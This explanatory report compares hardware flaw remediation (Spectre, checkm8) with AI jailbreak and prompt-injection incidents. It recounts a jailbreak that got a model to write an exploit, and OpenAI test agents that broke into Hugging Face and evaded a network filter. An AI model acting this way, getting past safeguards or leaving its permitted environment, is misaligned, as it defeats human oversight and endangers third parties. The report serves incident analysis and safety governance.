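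Processor makers also released microcode updates, which change some of a chip's internal control instructions. One update let operating systems restrict the processor's guesses about jumps. According to VMware, it stopped the attacks but slowed machines down, and retpoline appeared to offer similar protection with much less slowdown. In 2022, an attack called Retbleed bypassed retpoline. Its discoverers reported that defending against it slowed Linux by up to 14% on affected AMD processors and 39% on Intel ones.

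Newer chips have reduced the slowdown caused by some of the protections. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, found that hardware fixes had cut the slowdown tenfold for work that relies heavily on the operating system, but that it had stayed about the same for JavaScript. The overhead of complete protection was still too high for companies that run many customers' programs on one machine, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference talk *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (2022). The talk argued for isolating memory instead of adding a separate patch for each attack.

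### Eight years of new variants

Researchers began finding ways around the defences within months. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) described a variant in which the processor speculatively writes data beyond the end of a list, defeating some of the early protections. By August 2023 Intel listed 11 attacks of this general kind that still needed software defences on its newest server processor, including both original Spectre variants. An attack from 2025 works even if the processor perfectly isolates one program's predictions from another's, because it gets the operating system to mistrain the predictor.

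In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan at MIT published TONTOU, an attack that exploits the gap between when a processor clears its predictions and when it next uses them. On one AMD processor, the gap was two instructions wide. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that TONTOU found and leaked the file of encrypted Linux passwords in 5 of 10 attempts. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reports that one attempt takes 18 minutes. The attack reads about five bytes a second, so a gigabyte would take more than six years and an attacker has to know where to look. AMD released a patch for Linux. Intel paid the researchers a reward but planned no further defence, arguing that a real attack would depend on too many conditions.

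VUSec published the next attack, *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), on 29 September. It affects programs that generate machine code while they run, as browsers do. When such a program replaces old code with new code in the same place, the processor may keep its old predictions and jump to the wrong point in the new code. Linux had been clearing these predictions since July, Oracle randomized the code's location, and Mozilla considered clearing predictions in Firefox but gave priority to site isolation, according to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*. An attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, as Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* notes.

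Better hardware has not ended the problem. *dfence* (2026) proposes a defence that changes both processors and software, but it focuses on two kinds of wrong guess, those about checks and those about earlier writes.

### Checkm8 and the iPhone's start-up code

When an iPhone starts, its processor first runs a small program called the boot ROM, which begins the chain of checks that the phone is running Apple's own software. Apple puts this program into the chip during manufacture and makes it read-only, because if an update could change it, an attacker might be able to change it too. As a result, Apple cannot correct a mistake in the program once the chip is made.

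On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on such a mistake. It affected iPhones from the 4S to the X, along with several iPads and other devices. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak on iPhone* (2019) put the total in the hundreds of millions. (On a phone, a jailbreak removes the maker's restrictions on what software can run.)

The harm was limited because an attacker had to have the phone, connect it to a computer and put it into a special recovery mode. CERT/CC also noted that restarting the phone ended the attacker's control. Checkm8 did not break the Secure Enclave, separate security hardware that protects the keys to the user's data. This was partly due to good planning, as Apple had designed the Secure Enclave on the assumption that somebody might break the boot ROM again, as had happened with the iPhone 4 in 2010 (Trail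 of Bits, *Tethered jailbreaks are back*, 2019).

Only new chips removed the flaw. The iPhone XS, XR and 11 were safe from checkm8, but in September 2019 Apple was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8. Trail of Bits thought Apple was unlikely to redesign the older chips, since it had not done so for the iPhone 4.

The replacement phones also had a permanent flaw. In June 2026 the research group Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the boot ROM of the XS, XR and 11, among other devices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes less than two seconds, though the attacker again needs physical access to the device and a special circuit board. Paradigm Shift told Apple first, then published working code even though no software patch could fix the flaw. The researchers did not show that they could break the Secure Enclave, but warned that control of the boot ROM might help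 others attack it. Phones with newer chips appear to be safe. The Hacker News recommends that organisations with sensitive data list the affected devices, replace them first and control who can plug them in.

### What the two cases have in common

Although the flaws are very different, makers and owners handled them in similar ways.

| Practice | Spectre | Checkm8 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect at other layers | Browsers and operating systems block known attacks | The Secure Enclave protects the keys |
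| Accept a cost | Programs run more slowly, and Intel left some risk in place | Apple went on selling vulnerable models |
| Isolate what matters most | Chrome separates websites | Owners restrict physical access to sensitive devices |
| Correct the next generation | New chips make some defences cheaper | New chips removed this flaw |
| Let old units age out | Old processors rely on slower software defences | Old phones stay vulnerable until their owners replace them |

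Measuring the slowdown from Spectre protections led to much better decisions about them. Google could compare a 10% slowdown with a 19% one and decide whether the extra protection justified the difference. A model's maker can publish similar figures, such as how many harmless requests a filter refuses or how many tasks an assistant can no longer finish after losing a permission.

The makers also stopped relying on the flawed part. Chrome's engineers assumed that an attacker could read everything in a process, and Apple assumed that an attacker could control the main processor. David C of the NCSC recommends the same approach for prompt injection.

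### How well the comparison fits AI

Few people seem to have explicitly compared AI flaws with Spectre. *The Spectre of AI*, by the browser maker Ulaa, argues that prompt injection, like Spectre, comes from the feature that makes the product useful. Ulaa has a product to sell, and it claims that removing speculative execution would reduce a processor's performance by 20–40%. That estimate looks low, since Mcilroy and colleagues measured a 2.8-fold slowdown from barriers alone, though they tested only JavaScript.

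*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) instead compares language models to old telephone networks, which carried calls and control signals on the same line. Telephone companies eventually separated the two, but the article argues that such a separation is impossible for language models. *Unpacking Prompt Injection* (Williams, 2026) reports advice to assume failure, limit the impact and prepare to recover. The hardware cases suggest much the same, though Williams doesn't rely on a hardware precedent.

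The maker of a hosted model can replace the weights within hours, whereas Apple had to wait for hundreds of millions of people to buy new phones. The model maker therefore has less excuse for keeping a flawed version in use once a better one exists. But a new version may have the same flaw, just as new processors were still vulnerable to Spectre.

A bigger difference is that engineers understand how Spectre works. This let Mcilroy and colleagues prove that poisoning stops one variant in a simplified model of a processor. They showed that after the processor guesses wrong, the program can read only addresses it could also have read legitimately, or address zero, which they assume holds no secret. Nobody can yet write a comparable proof about when a language model will refuse a request. But the Spectre proof did not cover other variants, and researchers were still getting past processor defences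 eight years after the first attack. Makers of AI models, who understand their flaws less well, should probably expect at least as many surprises.

The separate layer may also be weaker in an AI product. The Secure Enclave is separate hardware from the processor that checkm8 attacks, but a safeguard classifier is another trained model, so wording that fools the main model may also fool the classifier. Permission checks are closer to the Secure Enclave because they are ordinary code.

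But permissions do little against a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, because the answer itself is dangerous. Site isolation keeps secrets out of the attacker's reach, and the nearest equivalent for a model is leaving the dangerous material out of its training data.

checkm8 did limited damage largely because an attacker needed physical access to the victim's phone. Anyone with an account can send a jailbreak to a hosted model from anywhere, although the maker can watch for attacks and close accounts. Once a model's weights are public, attackers can work on their own copies, so there is no equivalent to controlling who has access to the device.

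## A case from report to closure: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, suspended it for every user because of a reported jailbreak, and brought it back with a new safeguard, within 22 days. The US government, Anthropic and outside experts disagreed about whether there was anything to fix and what a fix would be.

### Release and suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and let only a small group of trusted partners use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, so classifiers checked its conversations and passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Help Net Security's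 *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these extra blocks a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should unlock some of these requests and not the model's dangerous abilities.

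Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they asked the model to read particular code and fix its flaws, and the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from unnamed sources on both sides. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies had also called by Friday morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it.

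The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's first call, users had lost access to Fable 5.

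### What each side meant by a fix

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. In Sacks's view, only the guardrails separated a consumer product from a cyberweapon, so any way past them was serious.

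The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 without waiting for a review body that a recent executive order had called for, and of knowing that a jailbreak could occur. The article objects that everyone who works closely with these models knows that jailbreaks can occur, and that what matters is how severe a jailbreak is and how quickly the maker responds. If officials wanted guardrails that nobody could get around, no developer could have satisfied them. By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

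Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the evening of the order, called the bypass narrow. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic doubted that any developer could currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to detect and stop the attacks that succeeded. The safeguards had worked by that standard, and Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

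It is unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or refused only to withdraw the model. Sacks made his claim a day after Anthropic's statement, which does not address it. In the statement, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic could have switched the model off within ninety minutes, but it could hardly have retrained and tested a classifier in that time. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

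Amazon did not say publicly what repair it wanted. It said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the report is right, no change to Fable 5's classifiers could have addressed that concern.

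Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defence. Defenders need a model that can repair flaws and write tests to confirm that the repairs work. The model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and testing the repair may require repeating the attack.

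Her argument is strong, but few outsiders could check her reading of the report because she appeared to be the only independent expert who had seen it. Anthropic had chosen her, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

### Whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new

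Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government, Amazon and others, and tried the same tasks on other models. Those that found the same vulnerabilities included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities.

This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the vulnerabilities were simple. A more informative test would have used the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement does not describe such a test.

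The government and Anthropic were also comparing different things. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos. The official's claim was about what the model could do without its safeguards, whereas Anthropic had tested what the jailbreak produced. Both claims could be true, and the technique's effect on harder code would show which one mattered more.

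Anthropic's description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also slightly generous, because the model had written one exploit for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic's July list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block rates developing exploits as high-risk, even though defenders do this too. The list rates fixing simple or known vulnerabilities as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk. On the CJS scale published with the list, the jailbreak would still rate zero if it added nothing to existing tools.

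### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may still give information, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

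The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The set included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

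Sacks had asked for a patch, but the government accepted a mitigation. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and let them test new safeguards independently. Neither side has said how much these promises influenced the decision.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. MeriTalk reported that some of this work would temporarily go to Opus 4.8 while the company refined the safeguards. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this harm, since routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She expected that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5 and would have to use the weaker model for blocked tasks.

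Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 also limits what the repair can achieve. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, so an attacker who wanted only the results in Amazon's report could probably still get them from Anthropic. The new classifier is useful mainly if the technique would otherwise have given access to the stronger model's rarer skills.

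### What Anthropic did not publish

In its announcement, Anthropic does not say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on. If the classifier blocked 199 of 200 attempts, the technique's true success rate could still be above 2%, by the same 95% standard used for clean test results, but if it blocked 1,990 of 2,000, the rate is very probably below 0.9%. Anthropic also does not say whether the attempts included rewordings or only Amazon's own prompts.

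The rate of wrongful blocks is also missing, both before and after the change. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions covers all of Fable 5's classifiers, including those for biology, and counts correct blocks as well as mistakes. Without the rate of wrongful blocks, nobody outside the company can judge whether the added protection was worth the disruption to programmers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also tested the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong", but it does not describe the tests or give their results. The finding covered both the old and new safeguards, so it supports Anthropic's view that Fable 5 was well protected from the start but does not show how much the new classifier added.

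### How close the repair came to a patch

Heartbleed's repair met five conditions, and Fable 5's fully met only one of the first four. Anthropic could locate the cause only roughly. The classifiers had let through a kind of request they were supposed to block, but the company has not explained why they misjudged it. It did not need to know the reason to retrain them.

Anthropic could not change that cause without also blocking more harmless coding requests. But it reported no change to the main model's weights, so the damage was confined.

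The fix could be tested, and a government body repeated some of the tests, which rarely happens with a software patch. But the tests confirmed only that the attack now mostly failed. Anthropic reported in its own announcement that the fix did not meet the other half of the condition, that everything else still works.

The new classifier reached every copy of Fable 5 because the model runs only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. The process took 19 days from Amazon's call to the lifting of the controls, compared with six days for Heartbleed and about five months for EchoLeak. For nearly all of that time, the suspension protected the public from the jailbreak but also prevented them from using the model for anything else.

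### Whether the fix lasted

The fifth condition is that the flaw stays fixed. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* in June that people had got around the model's cyber restrictions within days of its release, but this was before the new classifier. No confirmed bypass of that classifier appears to have been made public by November. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic's own tests, two outside organisations and automated attacks by the company Gray Swan had found no critical-severity jailbreak, though this does not rule out less serious ones.

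Meanwhile Anthropic steadily loosened the safeguards:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology requests passed to a weaker model |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
| November | Fable 5.2 with revised classifiers | About 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, and 40% fewer in biology |

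The biology change shows how a developer can reduce wrongful blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's list of permitted and restricted content, with advice from internal and external experts. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be misused.

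Together, the two cyber reductions would leave about 16% of the earlier blocks (0.4 × 0.4). This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the first reduction in Claude Code alone and the second across several products. If it is about right, Fable 5.2 blocks less cyber work than Fable 5 did at launch, unless the June classifier had increased the blocks more than sixfold. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards remain as robust as Fable 5.1's.

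The September change also altered what counted as a flaw. Amazon's researchers had mostly obtained a list of vulnerabilities in June, and Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities for anyone. Anthropic still passes requests to write exploits to an older model, so the one exploit in Amazon's report would remain disallowed. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic had decided to allow much of the reported behaviour, as Moussouris had argued it should.

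For riskier work, Anthropic now relies more on knowing who the user is. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, which Anthropic had expanded by November. Smaller organisations may still find it hard to qualify, but Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 to scan their code without joining the programme.

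## Deciding when an incident is closed

The US government let Fable 5 return with a classifier that blocked most repeats of the reported attack. Many people would use the word "fix" for this, for correcting a line of code, and for switching off a feature. Remediation is everything done after an incident to remove a flaw or reduce its risk to a stated level, and it can have several quite different results.

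### Five states and a test for each

| State | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | The flaw is still there, but a temporary measure keeps it from doing harm | Repeat the attack on the live product, and search the logs for harm done before the measure took effect |
| Mitigated to a stated rate | The flaw still occurs, but less often than a limit set in advance | Test new variants of the attack, and show that the upper limit on the failure rate is below the target |
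| Cause removed | Whatever produced the flaw is gone | Name the cause, show that restoring it brings the flaw back, and show that variants fail without it |
| Residual risk accepted | Some risk remains, and a named person or body has agreed to it | Find the signed decision, which should give the rate, the possible harm and a review date |
| Product withdrawn | The maker no longer offers the flawed product | Check that every route to it fails, and list the copies other people still hold |

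An incident can close only when the maker removes the cause, withdraws the product, or reduces the flaw to a stated failure rate and gets a named party to accept the remaining failures. Containment should never close an incident, because somebody will eventually want the disabled feature back.

Developers closed Heartbleed by fixing its cause. Few flaws in a model's weights can be closed this way, because the developer would have to understand the cause well enough to switch it on and off. OpenAI's researchers came close with emergent misalignment, which they could increase or reduce by adjusting a single internal feature. For most jailbreaks and prompt injections, the realistic way to close an incident is to mitigate the flaw and then accept the remaining risk.

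It matters whether the company accepting a risk is also the one that bears it. An airline can accept the risk that its chatbot will give away some refunds, since the airline pays for them. But a company that accepts a risk to people who have never used its product is deciding for them, and they may well disagree.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act imposes several duties to correct flaws. Article 20 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act, it must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*). If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes.

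Withdrawal stops further supply of a system. A recall takes the system back from those who already have it, or disables it. The provider of a hosted system can do both in minutes, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded.

These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

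Under Article 73 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. A provider that replaces a model in a hurry should therefore keep the old weights, prompts and logs. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the delay to the other high-risk rules probably means it will have little effect until December 2027.

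A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is not in itself a high-risk system. Article 55 applies to the most capable of these models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the 2024 timetable, these duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

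Under Article 93, the Commission can ask such a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments in talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This declaration is the closest the Act comes to officially closing an incident, but the flaw may still be in the model after the Commission's case ends.

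Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they meet the general-purpose duties. Under the 2025 version, signatories should update the AI Office at least every four weeks on an unresolved serious incident and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They should analyse the root cause, but the Code has no test for when an incident is resolved. Signatories also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its own Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

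None of these rules defines an adequate fix. Article 20 comes closest by requiring conformity with the Act, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. A provider that reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 30% to 0.2% could not tell from the text whether that was enough.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Vehicle regulators have more experience judging whether a software update worked. When a US carmaker finds a safety defect, it reports the defect and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This counts as a recall even if the maker sends the remedy over the internet. If NHTSA doubts the remedy, it can open a "recall query", which may lead to a new or wider recall.

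In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls in Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, might not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had spent two years investigating roughly 1,000 crashes. The defect was in the controls around the driving system, so it resembled a weak permission check more than a flaw in learned weights.

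Tesla reached nearly every car. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by 28 January 2026. But in April 2024 NHTSA had already opened a recall query to find out whether the remedy was adequate. It had several reasons:

- At least 20 crashes had involved cars with the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).
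- NHTSA tested cars before and after the update with the camera obscured, and could not find a difference in when the warnings to the driver began.
- Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, as ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported.
- Tesla had made later updates that appeared to address the same concerns but had not included them in the recall. F&I and Showroom quotes NHTSA as saying that it would consider why.

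The crash count is the weakest of these. With two million cars on the road, 20 crashes could mean that the update had failed or that it had prevented many others, depending on how far people drove with Autopilot before and after. NHTSA's own test is much better evidence because it measured the behaviour that the update was supposed to change. The 98.8% is little evidence of safety because part of the protection is opt-in, so a car can have the new software and still run without it.

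### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall was closer to repairing a trained model. Its robotaxis had long included features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, some robotaxis that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. This was a regression because the older features had not caused the problem before the update.

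Waymo gives its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It does not say whether engineers changed learned weights, ordinary code or both, although driverless cars commonly use trained models to predict what other road users will do. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after every vehicle had been corrected.

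Reports of violations continued after the repair, even though it was excellent by the usual measures of speed and coverage. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), though some may have happened before the update reached every vehicle. By 1 December the district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year.

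Waymo and a school district also tested the software together for four hours, using two Waymo cars and seven district buses from different manufacturers, according to testimony published by the Oregon Legislature. A school official said that Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" after the test. A test this short could not have ruled out further violations. Even if each car had met a bus every two minutes and the cars had stopped correctly all 240 times, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 1.25%.

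One later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the case.

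The January incident would have happened even if Waymo had completely removed the cause it described in the recall. Whether it counts against the remedy depends on how one defines the flaw. If the flaw is the software incorrectly classifying the robotaxi as blocking the bus, the incident is a separate problem, but if it is driving past stopped school buses, the remedy was incomplete. The broader definition is better for deciding on closure, because the children are in the same danger whatever the cause.

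### Whose standard to use

Waymo and the school district also applied different standards. Waymo said it believed the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers at handling school buses. People often break this law, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January case. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses until it could guarantee that its vehicles would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

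Waymo therefore accepted the remaining risk itself, over the objection of the people responsible for the children. Its comparison with human drivers is useful for judging whether robotaxis make roads safer overall, but it is a poor reason to close an incident when Waymo could keep the vehicles away from school buses for a few hours a day at modest cost.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. The agency has not yet found that the remedy failed, but it will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later violations.

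Most of the violations could have come after the update even if it worked fairly well. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished correcting it, and nearly a year then passed before the query. Suppose there were 20 violations in the two months before the update and 30 in the 12 months after. Then 60% came after the update, but the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Outsiders cannot calculate this rate because NHTSA's filing marks the total count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

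Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a vehicle gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and acts on it. The claim would mean much more if Waymo also said how many stopped school buses its vehicles had met since March.

Waymo handled a later problem more cautiously, containing the flaw before repairing it, which it had declined to do around Austin's schools. After trouble around construction zones in 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it had found and dealt with the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and resuming freeway trips on 25 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026).

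The incident may not have stayed closed. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported new recalls of all 4,488 Waymo vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The closed-lane problem sounds similar to the construction-zone problem, though the two may have different causes.

### How a regulator closes a case

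In 2026, NHTSA closed two investigations of Tesla software without requiring Tesla to prove that it had removed the cause. The larger investigation covered about 2.59 million vehicles with a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone. Cars using it had hit gates, garage doors and parked cars at low speed, with no reported injuries. Tesla sent out several updates to improve the detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, NHTSA then decided that the incidents were too rare and minor to justify further action. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect and that it could act again.

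The other investigation concerned unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. NHTSA opened it in 2022 and closed it in July 2026, citing the low hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Tesla had released an update in early 2022. NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened the case, then received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026 (TMTPost, *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查*, 2026).

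Reports can also decline because owners get used to a problem or sell their cars, so these figures don't measure the failure rate. Still, four years of falling reports after an update are better evidence than a few weeks of testing. In both decisions, a public body accepted a mitigation and kept the right to reopen the case. The maker of an AI model could close many incidents in the same way. This approach suits flaws that cause small, visible harms, but not flaws where one failure could be catastrophic, because nobody could safely wait for reports to decline.

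### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then had to decide when it could safely continue training and testing its models, since the break-in happened during a test and not in a product it could switch off.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had begun a two-week pause in training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

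The pauses contained the problem, but "confident" is a weak condition for ending a pause because it leaves unspecified what the safeguards must withstand, how often they may fail and who outside the company must agree. The September incident also shows that when OpenAI resumed work in August, it had not solved the wider problem of agents leaving their permitted environment, even if it had dealt with the particular route into Hugging Face.

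OpenAI's September proposal to require safety cases before training continues could make the condition stricter. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For a training run, the company would have to make a specific claim, such as that no agent can reach the open internet, and support it with evidence that others can challenge.

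How much this would help depends on who reviews the argument. A company under pressure to resume has an incentive to accept its own argument. The model's behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. Evidence about the network is stronger because engineers can check which connections the network allows, regardless of what the model tries to do.

### A closure record

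A written record makes it harder to call an incident closed when it is only contained. The record below is for the hypothetical airline assistant that gave refunds to customers who falsely claimed to be supervisors.

The airline expects about 5,000 such claims a year. At the upper limit in the record, 10 or 11 of them would succeed, costing at most about €2,100 because larger refunds now need a person's approval. At that rate of roughly one false refund a month, four or more would occur in the same month by chance only about once in 80 months, so the airline treats that many as a signal to reopen the case.

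| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The assistant gives refunds to customers who falsely claim to be supervisors |
| Cause | The weights: post-training rewarded answers that customers rated highly. The refund tool also allowed any amount |
| Measures | Day 1: refunds above €200 need a staff member's approval. Day 24: the maker replaced the model with a retrained version |
| Failure rate before | 900 of 3,000 test messages (30%) |
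| Failure rate after | 2 of 3,000 new test messages (0.07%), with a 95% upper limit of 0.21% |
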